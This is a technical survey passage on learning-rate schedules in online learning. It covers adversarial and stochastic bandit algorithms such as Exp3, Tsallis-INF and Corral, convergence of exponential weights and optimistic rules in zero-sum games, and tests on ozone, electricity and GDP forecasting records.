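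With η_t = 2/√t, the regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 against any adversary. If one option has a lower mean cost than each other option i, by a gap Δ_i, the regret is also at most the sum of (4 ln T + 12)/Δ_i over the other options, plus smaller terms. The learner doesn't need T, the gaps, or the type of environment as inputs. A second version reduces the variance by subtracting ½ from the observed cost before dividing by the probability of choosing that option, then adding it back. With a rate of 4/√t, its adversarial bound is 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16.

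| Rounds, with K = 10 | Exp3, any adversary | Tsallis-INF, any adversary | Tsallis-INF with reduced variance, any adversary | Tsallis-INF, random costs with all gaps 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 960 | 1,266 | 1,569 | 4,454 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,597 | 12,650 | 7,722 | 6,130 |
| 100,000,000 | 95,971 | 126,492 | 65,104 | 7,806 |

The simple version removes the factor √(ln K) from Exp3's adversarial bound, but its larger constant makes the bound worse when there are fewer than 55 options. Its advantage on random costs is large but appears only in long games.

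One schedule fits both cases because of the square in the formula. With random costs, a worse option lags by about Δt after t rounds. Putting this lag and η_t = 2/√t into the formula gives a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). Choosing the option that often adds regret of Δ × 1/(Δ²t) = 1/(Δt) in round t, which sums to (ln T)/Δ, the best possible order. Choosing it less often would make it too likely that the learner has misidentified the best option. With a gap of 0.1, the probability 1/(Δ²t) is 0.0001 after a million rounds, while Exp3 with exact scores would give the same option a probability of about 10^(−21).

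Zimmert and Seldin's proof avoids estimating the gaps, because the estimates are too noisy. It bounds regret by a quantity that shrinks when the learner rarely chooses worse options, so regret appears on both sides of the inequality, as in the argument of Amir and colleagues about false reports. The logarithmic bound therefore holds even if the adversary shifts all costs up and down from round to round, as long as the average differences between options stay fixed. In simulations with such shifts, Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian rule that chooses options according to how likely they are to be best, had almost linear regret.

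The proof assumes a single best option, though Zimmert and Seldin report experiments suggesting that this assumption is unnecessary. But they also cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no learner can achieve both the best possible regret on random costs and the best possible expected regret against an adaptive adversary, if regret compares the learner with whichever option turned out to have the lowest total cost.

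### Setting the rate by balancing two terms

For many learners of this family, the regret bound has the form

(sum of η_t × z_t) + (sum of (1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}) × h_t).

The first sum, the stability term, accounts for overreaction, and the second, the penalty term, for slow commitment. For Exp3, z_t is at most K/2 and h_t, the entropy of the current probabilities, is at most ln K. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2024), in *Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, choose each η_t so that the round adds equally to both sums:

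1/η_t = 1/η_{t−1} + η_t × z_t/h_t.

If z_t and h_t stay at K/2 and ln K, this rule soon gives almost exactly √(ln K/(tK)), Exp3's rate based only on the round number t. If they shrink as the learner settles on an option, the speed of decay depends on their ratio. For Tsallis-INF, z_t and h_t are always roughly equal, so the rule gives a rate of order 1/√t. This helps explain why a rate that depends only on t works there.

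If h_t never increases, the bound under this rule is at most four times the bound from the best non-increasing sequence of rates chosen in hindsight. If h_t can exceed its earlier values by a factor of up to ξ, the ratio is at most 4√ξ, and no rule can guarantee a ratio much below √ξ. This comparison treats z_t and h_t as fixed, but in practice they depend on the rates.

The rule allows powers other than ½, with regret of order √T against an adversary and ln T on random costs. The choice of power matters when options share structure, as in a linear bandit, where each option has d features and its mean cost is a weighted sum of them. Adversarial regret in this setting is of order √(BT), where B depends on the power. With five features and 1,000 options, B is about 632 at power ½ and 172 at power 0.96.

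*Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (Lee, Honda and colleagues, 2026) extends the balancing rule to a learner that never computes its probabilities. The learner adds fresh random noise to every estimated score and picks the option with the best result. Its estimates need the weight 1/p, where p is the probability of the chosen option, so it redraws the noise until that option wins again, which takes 1/p redraws on average. The balancing rule also needs probabilities, and the paper replaces them with a simple formula based on the option's lag, its rank and the previous round's rate. The learner then has guarantees for both random and adversarial costs with noise from any Pareto distribution of shape above 1. Earlier proofs covered only shape 2.

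### Raising the rate when an option becomes rare

Sometimes an option gets better only if the learner keeps choosing it. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues study a master rule whose options are themselves learning algorithms in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016). An algorithm that needs to explore before it does well may never get enough feedback to improve. They write that a decaying rate is "at odds with our learning goal", because the master should respond quickly when an algorithm improves after a bad start.

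The Corral method gives each algorithm its own learning rate. Whenever 1/p for an algorithm passes a threshold, where p is the probability of choosing it, the master algorithm multiplies that algorithm's rate by e^(1/ln T) and sets the new threshold to twice the current 1/p. For T = 10,000 rounds, each increase is about 11% and there are at most 13, so no rate grows by more than a factor of about 4.1. Corral also uses a formula in which 1/p grows only linearly with the estimated score, so probabilities shrink slowly.

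The proof of the step-by-step form shows why raising the rate helps. With full information, each drop in the rate added a term equal to the learner's distance from the comparator times the increase in 1/η, and this term caused the linear regret in Orabona and Pál's example. When the rate rises, the term is negative, and its magnitude is largest when the option is rarest. This offsets the algorithm's poor performance while it had too little feedback. In the total-score form, a higher rate would magnify the option's old deficit, so *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) subtracts a correction from the option's estimated cost before raising its rate. *Bias no more* (2020) uses rising rates to get bounds that hold with high probability.

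If each of M algorithms has regret of order √T when it runs alone, Corral's regret is also of order √T, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on M. Exp3 with extra exploration gets only T^(2/3). But Corral's initial learning rate has to be set from the regret bound of the algorithm it is meant to match. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no master algorithm can succeed in general, since an algorithm may have constant regret alone and break down when the master decides how often it gets feedback. Their guarantee therefore requires the algorithms' performance to degrade gradually as feedback gets rarer.

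### Following a best option that changes

Exp3.S, also by Auer and colleagues, adds the sharing step of fixed share to Exp3. For the version with costs, the fixed-share proof carries over with ηK/2 per round in place of η/8. With S switches and a share α, the switching regret against an oblivious adversary is at most

[ln K + S × ln(K/α) + (T−1−S) × ln(1/(1−α))]/η + ηKT/2.

For two options and one switch in 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 681 with the best settings, compared with 241 under full information. For K options and S switches in T rounds, the bound is of order √(TKS ln(TK/S)), which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also report for Exp3.P.

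These settings depend on S. If the learner tunes them for one switch and the best option changes ten times, the bound is about 3,300, compared with 1,860 if they were tuned for ten. Without tuning to S, the bound grows in proportion to S rather than √S.

With full information, the learner could run several copies with different rates and have a master algorithm combine them, for an extra regret of about 90. Under bandit feedback, the copies learn from cost estimates that depend on the master's choices. A copy may put a probability of 0.9 on an option that the master chooses with probability 0.001. The proof of Exp3 needs the option's probability p to cancel the factor 1/p that comes from the cost estimate, but here the product is 0.9/0.001, or 900, instead of 1.

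The Bandit-over-Bandit method avoids this by trying one setting at a time. It divides the game into epochs, restarts the learner in each, and uses an outer Exp3 to choose each epoch's setting from the total costs of past epochs. With five settings and 100 epochs of 100 rounds, the regret bound for the outer Exp3 alone is about 4,000. Longer epochs would increase this bound, and shorter ones would make the learner restart more often. Epochs of about √T rounds balance the losses from choosing settings and from restarting, at order T^(3/4).

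Daniely and colleagues proved that no learner that sees only the chosen option's cost can guarantee low regret on every interval at once, because a learner with low regret overall tries the other options too rarely. Suppose A always costs ½ and B always costs 1, and a learner guarantees regret of at most 2,355 over a million rounds, as Exp3 does. Each try of B adds ½ to its regret, so it tries B at most 4,710 times on average. If the rounds are divided into 10,000 stretches of 100, the expected number of tries of B must be below one half in at least one stretch. An adversary that knows the learner's rule can set B's cost to 0 in that stretch alone. With probability above one half, the learner never tries B there and incurs a cost of 50, while B costs nothing. In longer games, the stretch that the learner can miss grows like the square root of the number of rounds, and its regret there is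 proportional to the stretch's length rather than to the square root of that length.

Guarantees are still possible for one interval length chosen in advance. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) restarts Exp3 every M rounds and measures change by V, the sum over rounds of the largest shift in any option's mean reward. With K options and T rounds, the regret is at most about 2.62 × T√(K ln K/M) + 2VM. For two options, V = 1 and a million rounds, the best M is about 8,400 and the bound is about 50,000, or 0.05 per round.

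*Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) extends such results to a learner that picks a point in a d-dimensional region and sees only a noisy cost at that point. To estimate which direction is downhill, the learner moves a small distance h in a random direction and multiplies the observed cost by d/h and by that direction. The factor d/h serves the same purpose as 1/p. With four dimensions and intervals of 10,000 rounds, the paper's formula sets h to 0.2, so each estimate can be 20 times as large as the cost.

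Liu and colleagues' fast algorithm runs many copies of a learner, with different rates and starting times, on the same estimates. The distance h still has to be set for one interval length, so the guarantee covers only intervals up to that length. If the costs curve upwards strongly enough in every direction, the algorithm's switching regret is of order d√(ST), the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. For general convex costs it is of order √d × S^(1/4) × T^(3/4). A second algorithm achieves order d^(5/2) × √(ST) for general convex costs, but its running time is impractical. Both algorithms need to know S in advance, so Liu and colleagues use Bandit-over-Bandit when S is unknown.

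## Do the choices settle when the opponents are learning too?

In a game, each player's costs depend on the other players' choices, so the costs keep changing as long as everyone keeps learning. When two players have opposed interests, vanishing regret brings their average play to equilibrium, but not necessarily their current play. Whether a falling learning rate makes current play settle depends on the game, what the players see, and how fast the rate falls. Several convergence proofs require the rate to fall faster than 1/√t.

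### Why the averages settle

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 has a cost of 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ, and player 2 has the opposite costs, so the two costs always add up to 1. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½.

Suppose both players learn for T rounds, and let p̄ and q̄ be their average probabilities. Expected costs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so player 1's best fixed option would have cost T times its cost against q̄, and likewise for player 2 against p̄. The players' actual costs add up to T, so the sum of their regrets is T × (1 − player 1's lowest cost against q̄ − player 2's lowest cost against p̄). The quantity in brackets is the total that the two players could gain by deviating from their averages.

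The argument works for any zero-sum game. In matching pennies, if both players use the rate 2√(ln 2/t), each has a regret of at most 83 after 10,000 rounds, and the total possible gain is at most 0.017. The reasoning guarantees less at a constant rate because the bound on regret per round levels off at a multiple of the rate, as Cheung (2018) points out in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* shows that in two-player, two-option zero-sum games, gradient descent at any fixed rate still has regret of the best worst-case order, so the averages converge without a falling rate.

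### One lap of matching pennies

Now both players use exponential weights at a constant rate η, and each sees the other's probabilities. After each round, player 1's log odds of heads, ln(p/(1−p)), rise by η(2q−1), and player 2's fall by η(2p−1). In the table, η = 1 and player 1 starts out leaning slightly towards heads. Distance is the sum of the two players' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium, ½ ln(1/(4p(1−p))) + ½ ln(1/(4q(1−q))).

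| Round | p | q | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.111 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.162 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.235 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.325 |

Player 2 moves away from heads because player 1 favours it, player 1 then follows player 2 towards tails, and so on. One cycle takes about 14 rounds, and by the end player 1's probability is more than three times as far from ½ as at the start. The players' average probabilities over those 14 rounds are 0.496 and 0.546. By deviating from these averages they could gain only 0.05 in total, compared with 0.375 from their probabilities in round 15.

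The distance never falls, whatever the learning rate. Its slope is (2p−1)/2 in player 1's log odds and (2q−1)/2 in player 2's. Each update changes the log odds by η(2q−1) and −η(2p−1), so to first order the distance changes by η/2 × [(2p−1)(2q−1) − (2q−1)(2p−1)] = 0. The players therefore move along the tangent to a closed curve of equal distance, and a straight step along the tangent ends outside the curve, where the distance is larger. Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance by about 1 + η²/4.

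Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the edge, where some probabilities are zero, in every zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses all the options. Play also goes to the edge in games without such an equilibrium. Their result also covers networks of zero-sum games and other learners of the same family, including gradient descent.

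Cheung independently proved the drift to the edge for constant rates. If the game has a single equilibrium and it uses every option, then at small rates at least two of the probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover infinitely often. The continuous-time version of the rule circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, so the outward drift comes entirely from steps of finite size.

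### What a falling rate does to the spiral

Bailey and Piliouras state that the drift persists under decreasing rates. Cheung's wording, "mildly decreasing", is more exact. Matching pennies shows why the speed of the decrease matters. In the step-by-step form, where each cost keeps the rate of its own round, the distance grows by a factor of about 1 + η_t²/4 in round t. The product of these factors is bounded exactly when the squares of the rates have a finite sum.

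At η_t = 1/√t, a small distance grows about elevenfold in 10,000 rounds and keeps growing without limit. At t^(−3/4), it never doubles, because the squares of the rates have a finite sum. But it never shrinks either, and the players keep circling forever because the rates have an infinite sum.

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) gives a similar formula for chaos, where tiny differences in the starting point lead to entirely different play. It follows a small cloud of starting points and shows that, away from the edge, the cloud's volume grows each round by a factor of at least 1 plus a constant times the square of the learning rate. The conclusion also holds when both players lower their rates slowly.

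The total-score form behaves differently on this game because each drop in its rate pulls both players back towards an even split, which is the equilibrium here. At 1/√t, the pull multiplies the distance by about 1 − 1/t in round t, while the outward step multiplies it by only 1 + 1/(4t). A small distance therefore falls roughly like t^(−3/4), or by a factor of about 900 over 10,000 rounds. A small distance also shrinks at any other rate c/√t with c below 2, including the regret-minimising 2√(ln 2/t). In a game with an uneven equilibrium, the pull is not towards the equilibrium, so this calculation does not carry over directly.

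### When the players see only each other's draws

The inward spiral depends on each player seeing the other's exact probabilities, but in most real games players see only what the others did. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) studies two-option games in which every equilibrium is mixed, as in matching pennies. It covers learners that use only the opponent's average past play and the round number, including exponential weights in the total-score form with a clock-based rate. If such a learner guarantees regret of order √T against every opponent, its probabilities fail to converge with positive probability, even when the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy in every round.

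Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin for a million rounds. The number of heads typically differs from 500,000 by about 500. With 500 extra heads, player 1's two options differ in total cost by 1,000. At a learning rate of 1/√t = 0.001, that difference gives log odds of 1, so player 1 plays heads with probability 0.73, although the coin is fair. The same happens after a hundred million rounds, because the typical gap grows like √t while the rate falls like 1/√t. A learner needs this sensitivity to keep its regret at order √T, since a gap of that size might also be early evidence of a real bias.

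With the rate t^(−3/4), the typical log odds after a million rounds would be about 0.03 and would keep shrinking. That learner settles against the coin, but its regret bound is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T.

Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that play also fails to converge when both players learn in this way. They prove non-convergence for a learner facing any opponent whose average play stays at least slightly random. Giving extra weight to recent rounds, which helps when players see exact probabilities, does not help here.

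The results are stronger at constant rates. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, show that when players react to each other's draws, their strategies move away from the set of equilibria. D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024), in *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, prove that if such play settles, it settles on an equilibrium where, against each draw the others might make, all the options a player uses have equal payoffs. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, so play there cannot converge.

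### Games in which current play does settle

The results are better when the players' interests are less opposed. In a potential game, such as drivers choosing routes to avoid traffic, a single function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. D'Andrea and colleagues report an earlier proof that exponential weights with suitably decreasing rates converges to equilibrium in these games with probability one. The proof treats the falling rates as shrinking time steps, so play comes to follow a differential equation along which the payoff increases. Versions of the rule also converge under bandit feedback. At a constant rate, the payoff no longer has to rise even on average, and in some potential games the exact-probability version of the rule cycles or behaves chaotically.

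Convergence is fastest near a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose if it alone switched options. Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016) analyse the step-by-step form of exponential weights in *Exponentially Fast Convergence to (Strict) Equilibrium via Hedging*. If the players start close enough to the equilibrium and see exact expected payoffs, their distance from it after t rounds is at most a constant times exp(−a × (η_1 + … + η_t)), where a is the smallest loss any player would incur by deviating.

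Near a strict equilibrium, a falling rate only slows the players down. Every observation there favours the same options, so the players don't need a low rate to protect them from false signals. With a = 0.5, the exponential factor shrinks to 0.00009 after 100 rounds at a rate of 1/√t, but only to 0.01 at t^(−3/4) and 0.07 at 1/t.

If the players see only noisy payoffs, a run of bad luck can push them away from the equilibrium, perhaps permanently. Cohen and colleagues show that the same speed still holds, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if the rates are small and have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The condition on squares excludes 1/√t, but they remark that they need it because they allow noise with occasional very large errors. If large errors are rare enough, as they are when payoffs are bounded, any rate t^(−b) with b between 0 and 1 works.

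The game itself may also change while the players learn. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, consider players who each pick a point in a continuous region, such as a bid in an auction for bandwidth, and update it in the step-by-step form. They assume that the game approaches a strictly monotone limit. In a strictly monotone game, whenever the players move from one combination of choices to another, the combined change in their payoff slopes opposes the move. Matching pennies narrowly fails this condition because the two players' contributions cancel exactly, as they did in the distance calculation.

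With unbiased feedback, Duvocelle and colleagues prove convergence to the limit's equilibrium, with probability one, under three conditions on the rates:

- their sum is infinite, so that the players can travel any distance,
- the sum of each rate times the game's remaining distance from its limit is finite,
- the sum of each squared rate times the variance of the noise is finite.

If the game's distance from its limit shrinks like t^(−r), the choices settle under a learning rate of t^(−b) when b is greater than both 1 − r and ½, and at most 1. A rate of 1/t therefore works for every positive r. But it gives no useful regret guarantee, as the example with costs of 0 and 1 showed. Duvocelle and colleagues note that a fast-falling rate makes convergence more robust but may raise regret.

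The advice reverses when the equilibrium never stops moving. Suppose the games are strongly monotone, meaning that the push-back grows with the size of the move, and the equilibrium has moved a total distance of order T^r by round T, with r below 1. The rate t^(−(1−r)/3) then keeps the sum of squared distances between the players and the current equilibrium to order T^((2+r)/3). This rate is t^(−1/3) if the total movement stays bounded, and t^(−1/6), which falls very slowly, if the movement grows like √T. The proof requires a learner whose measure of distance has a bounded slope, which is true of gradient descent in a bounded region but not of exponential weights.

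### A learner against an opponent that always replies best

Zero-sum games can settle when just one player learns. *Last-iterate Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) pairs a learner in the step-by-step form with an opponent that sees the learner's current probabilities and plays the best reply in every round. The learner can use exponential weights, gradient descent or certain other methods.

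The opponent's replies turn the game into a minimisation problem. The learner's cost in round t is the worst that any opponent could inflict on its current probabilities, and this worst cost is a convex function of those probabilities, minimised at an equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies, the opponent plays tails when p exceeds ½, so the learner's log odds fall by η_t, and they rise by η_t when p is below ½. At a constant rate, the learner steps back and forth across ½ indefinitely, while at a falling rate the steps shrink to zero.

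Zhang and colleagues allow the payoff matrix C_t to change, as long as C_t = A_t + E_t, where E_t vanishes at least as fast as t^(−ε). A_t may keep changing forever within fixed bounds, but the learner's equilibrium strategies in A_t must approach a fixed strategy at least as fast as t^(−q). The class includes games in which A_t is constant, so the payoffs converge, and periodic games whose equilibrium doesn't change, such as matching pennies with the players swapping roles every round.

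The step size, 1/λ_t, corresponds to η_t and must satisfy three conditions. The steps must have an infinite sum, their squares must have a finite sum, and the steps multiplied by t^(−m) must have a finite sum, where m is the smaller of ε and q. The last condition makes the steps shrink fast enough to outweigh the game's drift. It requires m to be above 0.4 for steps of t^(−0.6), and above 0.2 for steps of t^(−0.8). A periodic game with a fixed equilibrium has no drift, so the condition holds automatically.

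Under these conditions, the gap between the learner's worst-case cost in round t and the lowest achievable worst-case cost shrinks faster than λ_t/t. After 1,000 rounds, λ_t/t is 0.063 for step sizes of t^(−0.6) and 0.25 for t^(−0.8). The guarantee applies to the learner's current probabilities, not their average. It does not cover the opponent, whose best reply may keep switching between options.

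To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues used a random 100-by-200 matrix of payoffs between −5 and 5 as the limiting game and added a disturbance that shrank to zero. They ran exponential weights and projected gradient descent for 1,000 rounds with a constant step and with steps proportional to t^(−0.6) and t^(−0.8). Both algorithms converged with the two decaying steps but not with the constant step. They comment that larger steps converge more slowly and that this is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem's bound is tighter for the larger of the two decaying steps, t^(−0.6).

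The condition that the squared learning rates have a finite sum rules out 1/√t, the schedule with the best order of worst-case regret, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. Any allowed power t^(−b) has b above ½, so its regret bound is weaker, even in the total-score form. For ten options and a million rounds, the bound is 0.0092 per round at t^(−0.6) and 0.0026 at 1/√t. The step-by-step form that Zhang and colleagues use has no such general guarantee for exponential weights.

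The theorem excludes 1/√t learning rates because of how it is proved, and this does not show that they fail. In matching pennies against a best-replying opponent, the learner's log odds end up within about 1/√t of zero, so its current play converges to an even mix at about the same rate. The theorem does not settle whether this holds across the whole class of changing games.

### Guessing the next cost

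Changing the update rule can also make both players settle. An optimistic learner treats the latest costs as a forecast of the next ones, so in each round it counts the latest costs twice and subtracts the costs from the round before. An extragradient learner makes a trial move, observes the costs there, and uses them to make its real move from the original point.

The next table shows the size of the imbalance after 100 rounds of matching pennies under these rules, as a multiple of its starting size. The rate is constant at 0.2, and the starting imbalance is small.

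| Rule for both players | Same game every round | Players swap roles every round |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Extragradient | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The optimistic forecast is nearly right when the game stays the same, so it corrects the outward step, but when the roles swap every round it has the wrong sign and makes the drift worse. Swapping doesn't affect the extragradient rule, because it evaluates the current round's game before moving. But the rule has to evaluate each round's costs twice, which players in a real contest can rarely do. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Feng and others that established this contrast for periodic games, and present their own learner as converging in periodic games where optimistic gradient descent fails.

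Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that optimistic exponential weights brings the players' current probabilities to equilibrium in fixed zero-sum games. The learning rate doesn't need to fall. For two players with different rates, *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) gives the condition that the product of the rates times the square of the largest payoff must be at most 1/6. For equal rates and payoffs of at most 1, this allows any rate up to about 0.41, and simulations suggest that somewhat higher rates work too. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) reports that the players' regret also stays below a constant in zero-sum games if both use the rule. Against an arbitrary opponent, the worst-case regret is still of order √T.

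### Settling quickly requires forgetting

Optimistic exponential weights can take arbitrarily long to settle. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) constructs zero-sum games with two options per player in which one option has an equilibrium probability of about δ. After about 1/δ rounds, the players could still gain a constant amount by deviating. Since δ can be as small as one likes, no bound on the settling time holds for all two-option games.

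The cause is the running total. While the players circle close to the edge, one option builds up a large lead, and the learner must work off that lead before it can respond to a change in the other player's behaviour. The argument covers a broad group of optimistic learners in the total-score form, not only exponential weights. Optimistic gradient descent in the step-by-step form stops at the edge and discards the surplus, as plain gradient descent did when following a changing best option. With this rule, the possible gain from deviating falls at order 1/√T in every zero-sum game of a given size, and lower bounds reported in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* show that the rule cannot do better. The 2024 paper conjectures that decreasing the learning rate would not solve the problem for total-score learners.

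Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, work out how slow the rule is in games with a single equilibrium that uses every option. If the least likely option has equilibrium probability δ, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a fraction of order exp(−1/δ) per round, and they prove that this dependence on δ is exact. Ignoring constants, that fraction is about 1 in 22,000 for δ = 0.1 and 1 in 485 million for δ = 0.05. Near the edge, where some option's probability is close to zero, large changes in the scores barely move the probabilities, so the optimistic correction has almost no effect.

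When each player has two options, the players come close to an equilibrium at least once in the first T rounds, in the sense that the possible gain from deviating is of order 1/√T, up to logarithms. This improves on an earlier bound of T^(−1/6). In some games, though, their probabilities stay far from the equilibrium in all of those rounds. This is possible because, when some probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a player can be far from its equilibrium probabilities and still have little to gain by changing them.

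Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by converting convergence of averages into convergence of current play. Each player runs its learning rule privately and plays the running average of the strategies the rule has produced, so it sees costs against the opponent's running average. The learning rule needs the costs against the opponent's latest private strategy. The player recovers these by multiplying the costs it sees in round t by t and subtracting t−1 times the previous round's costs. Since the players now play the average in each round, the guarantee given by the sum of regrets divided by t applies to their current play.

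The method also works for exponential weights with a learning rate that falls on the order of 1/√t. The algorithm's averages approach equilibrium at the same speed. Both players must follow the method and see exact expected costs. If the adversary doesn't follow it, the recovered costs can be as large as t, and the regret bound no longer applies.

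## What do tests on recorded data show?

Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand or ozone level is a full-information problem, because every forecast can be scored a day later. The best forecaster often changes with the season or the economy. Three studies ran exponential weights and related rules on such records. On the electricity data, the best learning rates were at least about fifty times the recommended ones, and sometimes thousands of times. Once the rate was sensible, lowering it over time changed the errors by about 5% at most. Rules that can shift weight away from a previously good forecaster, or that set their rate from the observed costs, often reduced errors by more.

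### The records

*Ozone ensemble forecast with machine learning algorithms* (Mallet, Stoltz and Mauricette, 2009) combines computer models of air pollution over western Europe. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) combines forecasts of electricity demand in Slovakia and France. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) forecasts growth in US gross domestic product (GDP). Its forecasters are echo state networks, which are neural networks with random, fixed internal connections and a fitted output layer.

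| Record | Forecasters | Scored period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily ozone peaks at 241 stations | 48 | Summer 2001, after 30 days of practice | 96 days |
| Slovak demand, 11:00 to 12:00 | 35 | 2005–2007 | 1,095 days |
| French demand, every half hour | 24 | September 2007 to August 2008, without holidays | 320 days |
| US quarterly GDP growth | 1,000 in each of 16 pools | 2008–2019 | 48 quarters |

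In all three studies, the learner predicts a weighted average of the forecasts, and the cost is the squared error. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, so a combination can beat every individual forecaster. The ozone and electricity studies report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

### The recommended rate was far too low

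Devaine and colleagues tested two versions of exponential weights. In the first, each forecaster's loss is its own squared error, so regret compares the learner with the best single forecaster. In the second, forecaster i's loss is 2 × (combined forecast − actual demand) × (forecast i), which is the slope of the learner's squared error with respect to forecaster i's weight. If the combined forecast was too high, the highest forecasts get the largest losses, and weight moves towards forecasters whose lower forecasts would have offset the error. Regret on these losses is an upper bound on how much the learner's total squared error exceeds that of the best fixed mixture of forecasters.

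The table gives the RMSE on the French data in gigawatts. The theoretical rate is around 10^(−6).

| Learning rate | 10^(−6) | 10^(−5) | 2 × 10^(−4) | 10^(−3) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging errors | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Charging slopes | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.640 | 0.629 |

At the theoretical rate, the learner had an RMSE of 0.724, the same as the simple average of the available forecasts, so it had in effect learned nothing. When it scored the forecasts by slopes, its error fell by 13% at the best rate, and any rate from 0.02 to 2 did about equally well. When it scored them by errors, high rates made it worse than the simple average because it followed the best single forecaster, which had an RMSE of 0.782.

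The Slovak data show the same gap. For the version that penalizes errors, the recommended rate was 8 × 10^(−8) and the best rate in hindsight was 4 × 10^(−6), about 50 times the recommended one. For the version that penalizes slopes, the best rate was 10^(−4), about 5,000 times the recommended one.

Much of the gap comes from the scale of the costs. Demand in this record stays below 1,020 megawatts, so the theorem has to cover squared errors of up to about 1,040,000, although a typical squared error was about 900. Even at the theorem's recommended rate, the bound allows regret of about 84,000 per day, so the guarantee was very weak on this record. At the rate that did best for the version charging errors, the bound exceeds the largest possible cost, so that learner had no guarantee.

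Devaine and colleagues add that theoretically tuned, time-varying rates also did poorly, but they give no figures. They instead use a method they credit to Vivien Mallet, first author of the ozone study. It runs a copy of the learner for every rate on a grid and uses whichever copy has the lowest total cost so far. The method has no proven guarantee, but its RMSE on the French data was 0.640, close to the 0.629 of the best rate in hindsight.

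The rate it picked on the Slovak data eventually settled or varied within a small range. This is weak evidence against decay, because a rate of order 1/√t falls by only 30% over the second half of 1,095 days, while neighbouring rates on even the finer grid differed by at least a factor of two.

### Does lowering the rate help?

On the ozone data, Mallet and colleagues compared a constant rate of 2 × 10^(−5) with a falling rate of 1.2 × 10^(−4)/√t, using the slopes of the losses for both. The falling rate starts at six times the constant rate, drops below it around day 36 and ends at about half of it. The falling rate gave an RMSE of 21.31 micrograms per cubic metre, 0.7% lower than the 21.47 for the constant rate.

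Even that small gain may not come from the decay, because the decaying-rate rule also counted yesterday's cost twice and the previous day's cost 1.25 times. The choice of forecasters mattered much more. Adding three forecasters, each a least-squares combination of the 48 models fitted to the last 10, 20 or 30 days, cut the constant-rate learner's RMSE to 19.77.

The GDP study gives the most direct comparison of learning rates, with a constant rate of 10,000 and a falling rate of 10,000 × √(ln K/t). These rates are large because the costs are tiny. A forecast that misses growth by one percentage point has a cost of 0.0001. If that were the largest possible miss, the recommended constant rate for 48 rounds and 1,000 forecasters would be about 10,700. If the largest miss were three points, it would be about 1,200.

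The table gives the mean squared error as a fraction of the error from always forecasting the average growth in the years before 2008. The 16 pools combine four network designs with four ways of varying the networks.

| Rule | Average over 16 pools | Best pool | Worst pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Exponential weights, constant rate | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
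| Following the leader | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| AdaHedge | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The falling rate beat the constant one in 14 of the 16 pools, but the largest difference was 0.03. The falling rate started about twice as high as the constant one, stayed higher through the first six quarters, and ended at 3,800. Those quarters fall in the financial crisis, so the gain may come from faster learning then rather than slower learning later. Ballarin and colleagues tried only one setting for each schedule, so their results don't show which rate was best in hindsight.

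AdaHedge, which sets its rate from the observed costs, beat both schedules in every pool, although a better constant rate might have closed part of the gap. It needs no setting that depends on the units of the costs, which addresses the scale problem in the electricity study. AdaHedge is the main advance since the earlier work. The electricity study did not test it, and the ozone study predates it.

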